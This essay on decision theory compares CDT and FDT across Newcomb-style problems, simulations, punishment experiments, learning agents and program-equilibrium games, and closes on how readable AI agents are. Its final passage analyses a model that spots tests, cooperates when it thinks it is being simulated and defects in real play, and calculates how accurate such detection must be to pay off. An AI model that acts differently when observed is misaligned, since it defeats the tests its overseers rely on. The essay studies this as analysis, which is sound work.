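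She can care somewhat less about her clone and still have reason to stay silent. If she gives her clone's years half the weight of her own, her best choice is to do whatever the clone does, and she should stay silent if she is at least 42% confident that the clone will. Silence is the better response to silence as long as the weight is above one ninth. Below that, she should confess whatever she expects the clone to do. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) quotes the economist Gordon Tullock's remark that the average human being is about 95% selfish. If that means giving other people's years about a twentieth of the weight of one's own, an average person would confess.

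In an assurance game, cooperation is the best response to cooperation, and defection is the best response to defection. Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier stopped defending *Morals by Agreement* in 1993, and came to think that a theory of cooperation should start from an assurance game, which involves plans and trust, rather than from the prisoner's dilemma. This later view gives critics of CDT less support, because a CDT agent can cooperate in an assurance game whenever she is confident enough that the other player will.

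Caring about others gives the hitchhiker less reason to pay. Once he is home, paying just transfers $100 from him to the driver, so he would have to value her dollars at least as highly as his own. He would more naturally pay out of gratitude or because he hates to break his word. A reply to the 2023 comment extended Schwarz's point to motives like these, on the grounds that real people care about doing the right thing and about their integrity and reputation. If breaking his promise would make the hitchhiker feel worse than losing $100, he should pay according to CDT, and a driver who predicts him accurately will pick him up.

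A reader of Schwarz's report objected in 2022 that changing an agent's utility function gives up the distinction between goals and strategies. We could make almost any decision theory look good by changing what its followers want. This objection is reasonable if we are testing decision theories, since a fair test would hold the agents' goals fixed. But if we are asking who does well in the actual world, we have to consider the goals people have. Schwarz also concedes that *purely selfish* agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT.

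Conscience can fail to make someone pay a price that an FDT agent would pay. Suppose the driver wants $1,000, and breaking his word would bother the hitchhiker as much as losing $500. He would gladly pay $1,000 for his life, but he won't pay it once he is safe. The driver foresees this and drives on. A selfish FDT agent whom the driver could read would pay any price up to what the rescue was worth to him. Guilt may well increase with the size of the debt, but it won't necessarily increase enough to make the hitchhiker pay.

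Selfish CDT agents can also have ordinary reasons to cooperate. If they will meet again, or if word gets around, cheating today costs them business tomorrow. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* describes a standard maximiser in repeated dealings who defects only when this won't make others less likely to cooperate. *Translucent Players* (2016) covers a single meeting. Suppose cooperating costs you c and gives the other player b, and you think she will cooperate with probability β. You also think that if you switched to defecting, she would notice with probability α and defect too. By cooperating you expect βb − c, and by switching you expect (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is therefore better when

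αβb > c.

If the benefit is three times the cost and you are 80% confident that the other player will cooperate, you should cooperate as long as she has more than about a 42% chance of noticing a switch to defection. A CDT agent can accept this reasoning if changing its mind would itself give it away, because its choice then affects how the other player responds.

So CDT is at a disadvantage in fewer cases than Soares's essay suggests. It is at a disadvantage only when others formed their opinion of the agent before she chose, her choice can't change that opinion or damage her reputation, and she has no feelings that would make her do what they predicted. A selfish hitchhiker who has got home and will never see the driver again meets these conditions. People do deal with strangers they will never see again, but few people are that selfish.

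### People who profit from the compliant

Some people judge character to find victims, not the trustworthy partners that the argument from motive assumes they want. A swindler looks for someone who will trust him, and a loan shark looks for someone who will keep even a ruinous promise. An extortionist looks for someone who will give in, and may leave alone anyone disposed to refuse. They can all profit well by predicting who will comply, so the profit motive creates predictors who punish compliance as well as predictors who reward it.

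Gauthier partly answered this by distinguishing between broadly and narrowly compliant people, as Esmaeili explains. A broadly compliant person will cooperate on any terms that leave her even slightly better off than if nobody cooperated. Once others know this, they offer her almost nothing. If a joint project would earn $100, she might get $1. A narrowly compliant person cooperates only when the terms are nearly fair and the outcome is nearly as good as it could be for everyone. Gauthier counted only narrowly compliant people as constrained maximisers, so his argument doesn't support keeping every promise or trusting everyone who asks.

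An agent who follows FDT can lose money by believing a false story about a past prediction. In 2020, one of Schwarz's readers proposed a case that Schwarz restated as follows. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that on Monday she had read the paper on FDT, worked out that it would tell him to return the $9, and was so amused that she gave him $20 instead of $10. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9, because he reasons that this leaves him with $11, while a policy of keeping it would have left him with $10. A CDT agent would keep the full $20.

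If Alice's story is true, she loses a dollar, because she pays $11 for a $10 walk. She profits only if it's false and she would have paid $20 anyway, because then she gets back $9 that she had no claim to. With a policy of returning the money, Fred gains $1 from an honest Alice and loses $9 to a dishonest one, so he should adopt it only if honest Alices are more than nine times as likely as dishonest ones. The argument from motive gives him a reason to expect the opposite, since only the dishonest ones profit. This doesn't refute FDT, because Schwarz's version stipulates that Fred is convinced, and an FDT agent in real life could take the likelihood of fraud into account. But such an agent should be wary of people who claim to have already rewarded her for a choice she is about to make.

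Some employers have a motive to act as cross-problem anti-predictors. A company that wants a competitor's secrets may look for recruits who would betray their present employer, and a crooked salesroom may prefer people who would lie to customers. Such employers pay recruits according to how the recruits would treat someone else, as the demon in Newcomb's Revenge does, and they profit from it. They still need recruits to be loyal to *them*, and they are probably a minority, since they survive by exploiting businesses that depend on trust. But they are a better reason than Schwarz's demon to doubt that being trustworthy always benefits a person.

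### From promises to boxes

Unlike the driver, Newcomb's predictor gets nothing in return for the $1,000,000 she gives to everyone she expects to one-box. If she regularly paid this out of her own money, she would go bankrupt as surely as the demon who rewards two-boxers. Trade and natural selection therefore favour people who reward promise-keeping and conditional cooperation, but we can't infer directly from the profit motive which of these two benefactors we are more likely to meet.

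One-boxers can extend the argument by pointing out that the hitchhiker's choice is much like theirs. The driver has already rescued him by the time he has to pay, just as the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty by the time they choose. An agent who pays because she follows FDT will one-box for the same reason. If people reward her for honesty every week and a demon punishes her for one-boxing once in a lifetime, or never, FDT may be well worth following.

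But someone can be honest without being disposed to one-box. A CDT agent who hates to break her word pays the driver because she promised to. She has promised Newcomb's predictor nothing, and leaving the $1,000 would help nobody, so she takes both boxes. Schwarz says that his caring agent would do the same, and that such situations practically never arise. In ordinary life, the honest CDT agent collects most of the rewards that an FDT agent does, except when her conscience is too weak to make her keep a demanding promise or when nobody has asked for her word. Everyday trust is therefore evidence for one-boxing only to the extent that conscience and reputation don't produce the same conduct.

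Anyone who staged one of these games would need a motive other than profit from the player, such as showing off her powers of prediction. Newcomb's problem would suit that motive better than the Revenge, because an audience could see from the players' choices how often she was right. This is a slight reason to expect Newcomb's predictor more often than the demon, which is enough to favour one-boxing if their prizes are equal and neither errs.

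## What have simulations and experiments found?

If predictors mostly reward trustworthy dispositions, agents with those dispositions should multiply wherever success brings more offspring. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) tested this by simulating FDT and CDT agents competing in three games. FDT agents did well in all three. But none of the games punishes the dispositions that FDT recommends, so the simulations assume that rewarding predictors are more common and can't be evidence that they are.

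### Topper's simulated populations

All three games use the same reproduction rule. In each generation, the agents play 100 rounds and the program adds up their earnings. It then copies 1% of the agents, mostly high earners, and removes 1%, mostly low earners. It also reassigns 0.1% of the agents to a random type.

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each player 7 points and mutual defection earns each 4, while a lone defector earns 10 and the other player earns 1. The population starts with 10,000 agents, split equally among Defectors, Cooperators and FDT agents. Defectors represent CDT agents, who always defect when they play this game once. Before choosing, each agent gets a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time.

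Only the FDT agents use the signal. They combine it with the known share of each type in the population, and they assume that another FDT agent who gets the same signal will make the same choice. As a result, they cooperate when the signal indicates a fellow FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation, an FDT agent earns an average of 6.8 points a round, a Defector 6.1 and a Cooperator 3.1. The FDT agents later take over the population.

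They also did well in six runs with random payoffs. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they never found it worthwhile to cooperate and spread no faster than Defectors. At about 65% accuracy, they eventually took over.

Gauthier's constrained maximisers die out if there are too few of them. Topper's FDT agents avoid this because they defect whenever cooperating wouldn't pay, and so earn as much as the Defectors. When Topper gave the Defectors a large head start, random reassignment slowly raised the number of FDT agents until the two types were about equally common. The FDT agents then began to cooperate with one another and won. Without reassignment, Defectors continued to outnumber them by about nine to one. (By Topper's own formula, cooperating should pay once FDT agents make up about 7% of the population, so the program may not match the description exactly.)

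This game favours FDT in a way that Topper doesn't discuss. The signal identifies an agent's type, not what the agent will do. FDT agents would usually defect against an agent whom the signal labelled a Defector, even if she made the same choices as they did. So the game is partly a theory-targeting environment that rewards FDT. Topper could reply that FDT agents have a good reason to treat each other differently from other agents, since their choices are correlated. But a win in this game is still weaker evidence in favour of a cooperative disposition than it first appears.

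The second game is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. One box always holds 1,000 points. The other holds 10,000 if the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expects that the agent would leave the 1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. FDT agents do leave it behind and CDT agents don't, so on average they earn

FDT: 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910

CDT: 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100.

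Topper started with 3,000 agents, half FDT and half CDT. FDT agents spread so fast that the population after 200 generations was the same even when all the agents started as CDT.

Topper then chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, with the accuracy between 50% and 100%. FDT agents quickly took over in three of the first six runs. With a less accurate predictor, one-boxing is worthwhile only if the larger prize is relatively large. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, for example, the larger prize must be more than three times the smaller. Otherwise, FDT agents take both boxes too, and neither type has an advantage.

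The third game has no predictor. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and earns more the closer she comes to two thirds of the average guess. FDT agents assume that other FDT agents will guess as they do, while Topper's CDT agents leave other CDT agents out when they estimate the average. If the population is one third FDT agents, one third CDT agents and one third random guessers, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is two thirds of the average. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT, even if CDT agents make up 80% of it at the start. Topper concedes that this version of CDT is rather shallow. CDT allows an agent to work out what other CDT agents will guess, so these agents lose because Topper left that step out of their reasoning.

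### Adding anti-predictors

Topper argues, much as Soares did, that the transparent game resembles a good deal of human life. That may be true, but it amounts to claiming that rewarding predictors are common. Topper's simulation assumes this by having every agent meet a rewarding predictor in every round.

We can see how much this matters by having a demon like the one in Newcomb's Revenge run some of the rounds. Everyone takes both boxes in the demon's rounds. He puts 10,000 points in the second box if he predicts the agent would take both boxes in the transparent game, and he is also right 99% of the time. One-boxers earn an average of 1,000 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 1,100 points per round from him, and two-boxers earn 1,000 + 0.99 × 10,000 = 10,900.

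| Share of rounds with the demon | One-boxer's average | Two-boxer's average | Two-boxers' share of births, if half the population are two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Topper's game) | 9,910 | 1,100 | 10% |
| 25% | 7,708 | 3,550 | 32% |
| 50% | 5,505 | 6,000 | 52% |
| 75% | 3,303 | 8,450 | 72% |

Two-boxers do better once the demon has more than about 47% of the rounds. If he offered 100,000 points, they would do better once he had more than about 8%.

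The table assumes that FDT agents don't know about the demon. If they did, they would two-box whenever that earned more. Either way, selection favours whichever disposition the environment rewards, and we have to specify the environment before we run the program.

### People who pay to punish cooperators

Some people are willing to lose money to make a cooperative person worse off. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found such people among students in all 16 cities where they ran their experiment. The argument from motive, by contrast, suggests that people who punish trustworthiness will lose money and become rare.

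In one experiment, 1,120 undergraduates played in anonymous groups of four. In each period, every member received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so a member who contributed a token lost 0.6 tokens overall, while the other three gained 1.2 between them. Each member ended the period with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

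Each group stayed together for ten periods under each of two sets of rules. Members saw what the others had contributed under both sets, but only under one could they then pay to punish each other. Each token a member spent on punishment took three tokens from the person punished, who didn't learn who had done it. Herrmann and his co-authors use **antisocial punishment** to mean punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did.

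Students punished free riders to a similar extent everywhere, but antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, varied a great deal. It was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
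|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Contributions were lower where antisocial punishment (punishing people who cooperate) was more common, with a rank correlation of −0.90. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* describes an experiment that varied how many players cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. More cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, so antisocial punishment may have caused the low contributions in some cities, rather than the other way around.

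Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Students who were punished in one period did more antisocial punishing in the next. They couldn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects because they are the most likely to punish free riders. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some students may have wanted to come out ahead of the others, or resented do-gooders who made them look bad.

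Later work suggests that free riding didn't help people avoid punishment, even where antisocial punishment was common. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, used the same data to ask whether people who contributed more received more punishment overall. They didn't in any city; in most they received less, and in Riyadh and Muscat there was no significant relationship. This is compatible with the original finding, which compares each contribution with the punisher's own. Someone who gives 5 tokens may punish someone who gives 12, but both may punish someone who gives nothing.

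The differences between countries may also depend on repeated play. In *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey play a single round of a similar game with punishment, which left no opportunity for feuds. They predicted more antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey, but found slightly less there than in the other two countries. Americans and Britons still contributed more, mainly because they expected others to contribute more. Feuds may explain much of the variation found in 2008, though Weber and colleagues note that earlier one-shot experiments found antisocial punishment in Russia.

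The review *Punishment* cites a meta-analysis of 18 societies in which the option to punish raised cooperation more where people trusted each other more, although it also found signs of publication bias towards positive results. More cooperation doesn't necessarily leave people better off. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay and Rand (2025) tested 360 versions of a public goods game on 7,100 people. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss.

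In all these experiments, people punish acts that they have already observed. A CDT agent can deal with this as well as an FDT agent can, because the punishment is an effect of what she does, whereas an anti-predictor has already acted by the time she chooses. To study anti-predictors, an experimenter could let players interview each other and impose fines before anyone contributed. The closest thing to this in the 2008 experiment was revenge, because the avengers had to guess who had punished them and seem to have judged by how cooperative people were. The argument from motive has to allow for people like these, who harm cooperators at their own expense, but we don't know how often they act on predictions.

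### Can a learning agent settle on one box?

Drivers sometimes exploit a disposition they predict. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) cites reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars. If drivers know that a type of car rarely takes risks, they can cut in front of it. The car then loses time because of how they expect it to drive, even when it would have driven more boldly.

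Bell and her or his co-authors' question is what a machine will learn to do in such an environment.

They consider machines that learn by trial and error, using value-based reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate of the average reward from each action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another to see what happens. The learner's policy is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action. In this environment, the rewards depend on that policy as well as on the learner's actions.

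In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 points and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the learner's policy but can't foresee its random choices. The predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the learner's probability of one-boxing.

| Learner's probability of one-boxing | Average from taking one box | Average from taking both | Average from following the policy |
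|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to always one-box. But whatever its policy, the learner gets 5 more points when it takes both boxes than when it takes one.

A policy is **strongly ratifiable** if every action it might lead to is among the best available to an agent with that policy. The only strongly ratifiable policy in this game is always two-boxing, which is also the policy that earns least. An agent with that policy gets 5 points and would get nothing by taking one box. Always one-boxing isn't strongly ratifiable, because an agent with that policy gets 10 points but could get 15 by taking both boxes.

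Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, that policy must be strongly ratifiable in every situation the learner keeps encountering. They assume that the learner becomes ever more likely to take an action it rates highest, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. If some other action were better under the policy it had settled on, its accurate estimates would rank that action higher and the learner would switch. So it can't settle on one-boxing, even though one-boxing would earn it twice as much as two-boxing.

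But some learners never settle on a policy. Suppose a learner estimates the value of each action by its average past reward, and its estimate is 10 for one-boxing and slightly less for two-boxing. It one-boxes until it happens to try both boxes and gets 15. This can push its estimate for two-boxing above 10, so it switches. The predictor now leaves the opaque box empty, the learner gets 5, and its estimate for two-boxing falls below 10 again, so it goes back to one-boxing. If it experiments less and less often, it can one-box almost all the time without ever settling on that policy. A learner that starts with a low estimate for one-boxing may never learn to one-box, because whenever it tries taking one box, the predictor had predicted two-boxing and the box is usually empty.

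Other learners can settle on one-boxing. A learner that stops experimenting may never discover that two-boxing would bring it a larger reward. A learner that rates whole policies instead of single actions can discover that one-boxing is the better policy. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work that found such learners come to choose the policy with the best results.

The result also depends on what the predictor can foresee. If she predicts each act with 90% accuracy, including the learner's experiments, one-boxing brings 9 points on average and two-boxing brings 6, so even an ordinary learner will one-box. Bell's group considers its own version more realistic for AI, because a program can choose at random while others read the probabilities from its code.

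We therefore can't tell which predictors are common from what machines have learned. If a learner that rates single actions faced both Newcomb's predictor and the demon from the Revenge, it could settle only on two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, even if predictors outnumbered demons by a hundred to one. Topper's rule of reproduction is more sensitive to this ratio, because it copies whole agents according to their total earnings.

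None of the studies described here measured how often people or machines meet each kind of predictor. To do so, a researcher would have to collect cases in which someone treated a person according to a choice they expected her to make, and record how much she gained or lost. A bank that lends to an applicant because it expects her to repay would count as a rewarding predictor, and a crooked firm that rejects a job applicant because it expects her to be honest with customers would count as an anti-predictor. The researcher would also have to exclude cases in which the bank or firm was responding only to what the applicant had already done.

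## Does readable code make rewarding predictors common for AI agents?

A bank can only estimate whether a human applicant will repay a loan. If the applicant is a computer program and the bank has a copy, the bank can read its code, or offer the copy an imaginary loan and see what it does. The bank is then in much the same position as Newcomb's predictor. Some programs can already inspect one another. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) gives the example of smart contracts on Ethereum, a network on which programs hold and transfer money.

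Accurate predictors may therefore become common for AI agents. Whether they mostly reward cooperation depends on what they gain by it. Game theorists have studied this by letting programs play the prisoner's dilemma, for which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs:

| | Other program cooperates | Other program defects |
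|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Program defects | 3 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers a program's own score by 1 point and raises the other program's by 3. A program that can't influence the other's move should therefore defect, and two such programs playing each other get nothing.

### A program that cooperates with its copies

In *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) lets each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it moves. A pair of programs is a **program equilibrium** if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other kept theirs. Two programs that always defect meet this condition. So do two copies of a program that cooperates if the other program's text exactly matches its own and defects otherwise. Each copy earns 2, and a player who switched to any other program would earn at most 0 because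 the remaining copy would defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and points out that its cooperation is fragile. If two companies each wrote their own version with different variable names, the two programs would defect against each other even though they followed the same rule. The paper compares a world full of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A CliqueBot could carry a list of other programs to cooperate with, but its programmer would have to work out in advance which ones to include.

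CliqueBot also shows that a program can read code without rewarding good conduct. It responds to the other program's wording and ignores what that program would do, so it is close to a theory-targeting environment for the agents that meet it.

### Programs that look for proofs

Barasz and colleagues fix this fragility with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also encode statements about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

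It's harder to see what FairBot does when it meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, which looks circular, and mutual defection seems just as consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that they cooperate. It says that if a formal system can prove that a certain statement is true if it has a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself.

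1. Take the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If this statement has a proof, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. Peano arithmetic can establish this much from FairBot's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove the statement.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

FairBots cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages or search for proofs from somewhat different axioms.

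FairBot has one weakness from a selfish point of view. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 when it could have earned 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which has a second requirement. It must also be able to prove that the other program would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it and takes the 3 points. FairBot passes, as does another PrudentBot. (The second search needs slightly stronger axioms. To show that FairBot would defect against DefectBot, one has to show that FairBot's search for a proof will fail, and Peano arithmetic can't do that without assuming its own consistency.)

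Each program earns the following against each of the others.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to defend PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot. A cold virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so you are technically in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates. Nobody concludes that you should cooperate in return by infecting your friends.

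FairBot and PrudentBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem to programs that stop searching at a fixed proof length. Duclaux and colleagues describe his version of FairBot, DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Critch and two co-authors showed that two DupocBots cooperate as long as the limit is large enough. They don't need an endless chain of proofs about proofs, which would never fit within the limit.

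When programs can read each other's code, cooperating with strangers by default can lower a program's payoff. Duclaux and colleagues recently worked out what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. The two programs are the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. Nothing in the proof system depends on which word is which, so swapping them turns any proof into another proof of the same length. DupocBot's search therefore succeeds exactly when CupodBot's does, and the two programs make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects. It earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and loses 1. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other and earn 2 each, so by the same swap, two CupodBots defect against each other and earn 0.

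### Programs that simulate each other

A program could predict what another program will do by running it instead of proving what it will do. But the simulated program may start by simulating the first one, and so on forever. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) describes a program that avoids this loop. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program. The rest of the time, it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same.

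Suppose ε is 0.1 and the program plays against a copy of itself. It has a 10% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it simulates the copy, which also has a 10% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise starts a simulation of its own. Eventually one of these programs cooperates without running a simulation. The program that was simulating it then copies the move, and so does every program further up the chain. The chain has ten programs on average, including the original. Because it always ends in cooperation, both players earn 2.

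Against DefectBot, the program cooperates 10% of the time and copies DefectBot's defection the other 90%. It loses 0.1 points on average and DefectBot gains 0.3. That is a small price for a program that can't be sure whom it will meet, and it doesn't make defection attractive, because DefectBot would have earned 2 by cooperating. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability p earns

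3 × (0.1 + 0.9p) − p = 0.3 + 1.7p,

so it does best by always cooperating.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. His program applies the same idea to a single-round game. It is also easy to write, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it works even against programs that are hard to interpret. This matters for AI because we can run a neural network long before we can prove anything about it.

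### What a selfish reader rewards

Suppose you can read another program's code and care only about your own score. If the code is FairBot's, you can earn points only by cooperating. If it is CooperateBot's, you earn 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. So you reward conditional cooperation and exploit unconditional cooperation. An agent whose code you can read therefore has a good reason to be trustworthy towards those who would be trustworthy in return, as Gauthier's constrained maximisers are, but no reason to be generous to everyone.

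PrudentBot's second test makes it partly a cross-problem anti-predictor. It refuses to cooperate with programs that would cooperate with DefectBot, even though DefectBot isn't in the game. Barasz and colleagues prove that programs of this general type need some such test if they are to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Considering only how others treat them isn't enough. So unlike the demon in Newcomb's Revenge, PrudentBot benefits from considering how the other program would act in a game it isn't playing. This doesn't hurt one-boxers, because none of their theories recommends cooperating with DefectBot. A follower of FDT would defect against DefectBot, since its move doesn't depend on hers.

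Readable code favours conditional cooperation under CDT too, if the choice is which program to submit. A developer who submits FairBot causes readers to cooperate with it, just as a two-boxer who commits to one-boxing early enough causes Newcomb's predictor to fill the box. CDT does badly when the submitted program is itself a CDT agent that chooses its move after others have read its code. It reasons that its move can't change what they have read, so it defects, as the readers foresaw. For a similar reason, Barasz and colleagues call the game analogous to Newcomb's problem. But FairBot's rule covers only the prisoner's dilemma, so it doesn't settle whether an agent should give up $1,000 when the predictor gains nothing by rewarding it.

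### Stable but unfriendly bargains

Tennenholtz also proved a **folk theorem**, a theorem showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable, which makes program equilibrium less reassuring. Each player has a threat point, the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. Tennenholtz shows that if the players can reach an outcome by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and it gives each player at least her threat point, then some program equilibrium produces it.

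The proof uses a more elaborate CliqueBot. All the players submit the same text, which assigns each of them a part. Everyone plays her part if the texts match, but if one player submits something else, the others limit her payoff to her threat point.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the threat point is 0, because the other player can always defect and the best reply is to defect as well. If the first player cooperates with probability x and the second with probability y, they earn

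first player: 3y − x

second player: 3x − y.

Any pair of probabilities that leaves neither player below 0 can be a program equilibrium.

| First player cooperates | Second player cooperates | First player earns | Second player earns | Can it be stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 100% | 40% | 0.2 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 100% | 30% | −0.1 | 2.7 | No |

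In the lopsided bargain in the second row, the first player always cooperates and gets almost nothing for it. She still can't do better by changing her program, because the other program would detect the change and defect. The other program is technically a rewarding predictor, since she gets more by cooperating than by refusing.

The folk theorem therefore shows that readable code can support generous rewards for cooperation, but not that it will. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* describes later folk theorems that allow even more outcomes, including ones in which the players coordinate their random moves. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without a shared source of random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Simulation also works less well in larger groups. If Oesterheld's program met two others and simulated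 each of them with probability 0.9, every simulation would start 1.8 more on average, and the tenth generation would contain about 350 simulations. Cooper and colleagues find better programs for such cases, with and without shared random numbers. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium in all these models, because nobody gains by cooperating with a program that always defects.

### Which programs spread?

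Barasz and colleagues knew that a program can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. One of their examples, TrollBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program would cooperate with DefectBot. They thought nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot "arising naturally", and wondered whether there was an elegant way to formalize this reasoning.

Duclaux and colleagues provide some evidence, though they weren't asking about anti-predictors. They took eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and worked out how each would play against the others. They then simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those that score above average become more common. Each run started from a random mixture of the eight.

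Two of the other programs are cross-problem predictors with opposite incentives. TitForTatBot cooperates with exactly those programs that would cooperate with CooperateBot. DBot is an anti-predictor, because it cooperates with exactly those programs that would defect against DefectBot. In an even mixture of all eight programs, DupocBot earns the most, averaging about 1.9 points per game, and TitForTatBot comes second with about 1.6. DBot comes last with exactly 0, mainly because it cooperates with programs that defect against it.

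Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. In some runs only DupocBot survived, but in most it shared the population with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. DBot always died out. These simulations improve on Topper's simulations of FDT agents, which contained no anti-predictors. The result also supports the argument from motive, since a program that rewards others for defecting gives up points to them. A program that cooperated only if it could prove that the other would defect against FairBot would have the same problem. It would play as DefectBot does against each of the four programs in the earlier table, except that it would cooperate with DefectBot and lose a point.

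The result depends partly on which programs the researchers included. When they added two more, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. DupocBot's results against two of the programs also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. Under the other possible answer, the figure for the original eight programs was 95.9%. A more serious limitation is that all eight make a definite move against each opponent, so none can offer a lopsided bargain like the 40% deal. The simulations therefore show that cooperation can beat defection among programs that read each other's code, but not that the terms will be fair. DBot also cooperates with DupocBot as readily as with DefectBot, so we can't infer from its failure how a program that profited from harming conditional cooperators would do.

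### How readable are present AI agents?

The programs in these games are a few lines long, whereas a present-day AI agent usually contains a language model whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. When a company publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can simulate the model exactly. But an agent also has instructions, tools and a memory, and its owner may keep all of these secret. Someone who simulates the model without them may predict the agent's behaviour wrongly.

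When a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can only send the model questions and read its replies. That can give them a lot of evidence, but not proof. For example, a model that defects 3% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 100 tests in a row. Sometimes agents will know even less about each other, perhaps only that the same company made them.

Duclaux and colleagues studied partial readability. In this version of their game, each program gets a signal about which of the eight programs it is facing. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. They also varied how cautious the programs are. A program with a caution level of 50% cooperates if it is at least 50% confident of facing a program it would cooperate with under full transparency.

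| Caution level | Transparency needed, if the signal is about behaviour |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these levels. Below them, none did, and nearly all ended in universal defection. When the signal was about the text of the code, programs with a caution level of 50% needed only 7% transparency. These percentages don't carry over to real agents, which could be running any program, not just one of eight. But they suggest that a moderate improvement in readability could turn a population of defectors into one of cooperators.

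Some kinds of readability do not help. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what her program does without changing the information the other program receives, the only stable outcomes in which no player randomises her choice of program are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a model from outside has this weakness, because if the model can distinguish tests from real games, its owner can make it cooperate in every test and defect in real games.

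We can work out how good such a program would have to be at spotting simulations to exploit Oesterheld's program with ε at 0.1. Suppose it recognises correctly with probability a whether it is in a simulation or the real game, and cooperates only when it thinks it is in a simulation. It then earns

3 × (0.1 + 0.9a) − (1 − a) = 3.7a − 0.7.

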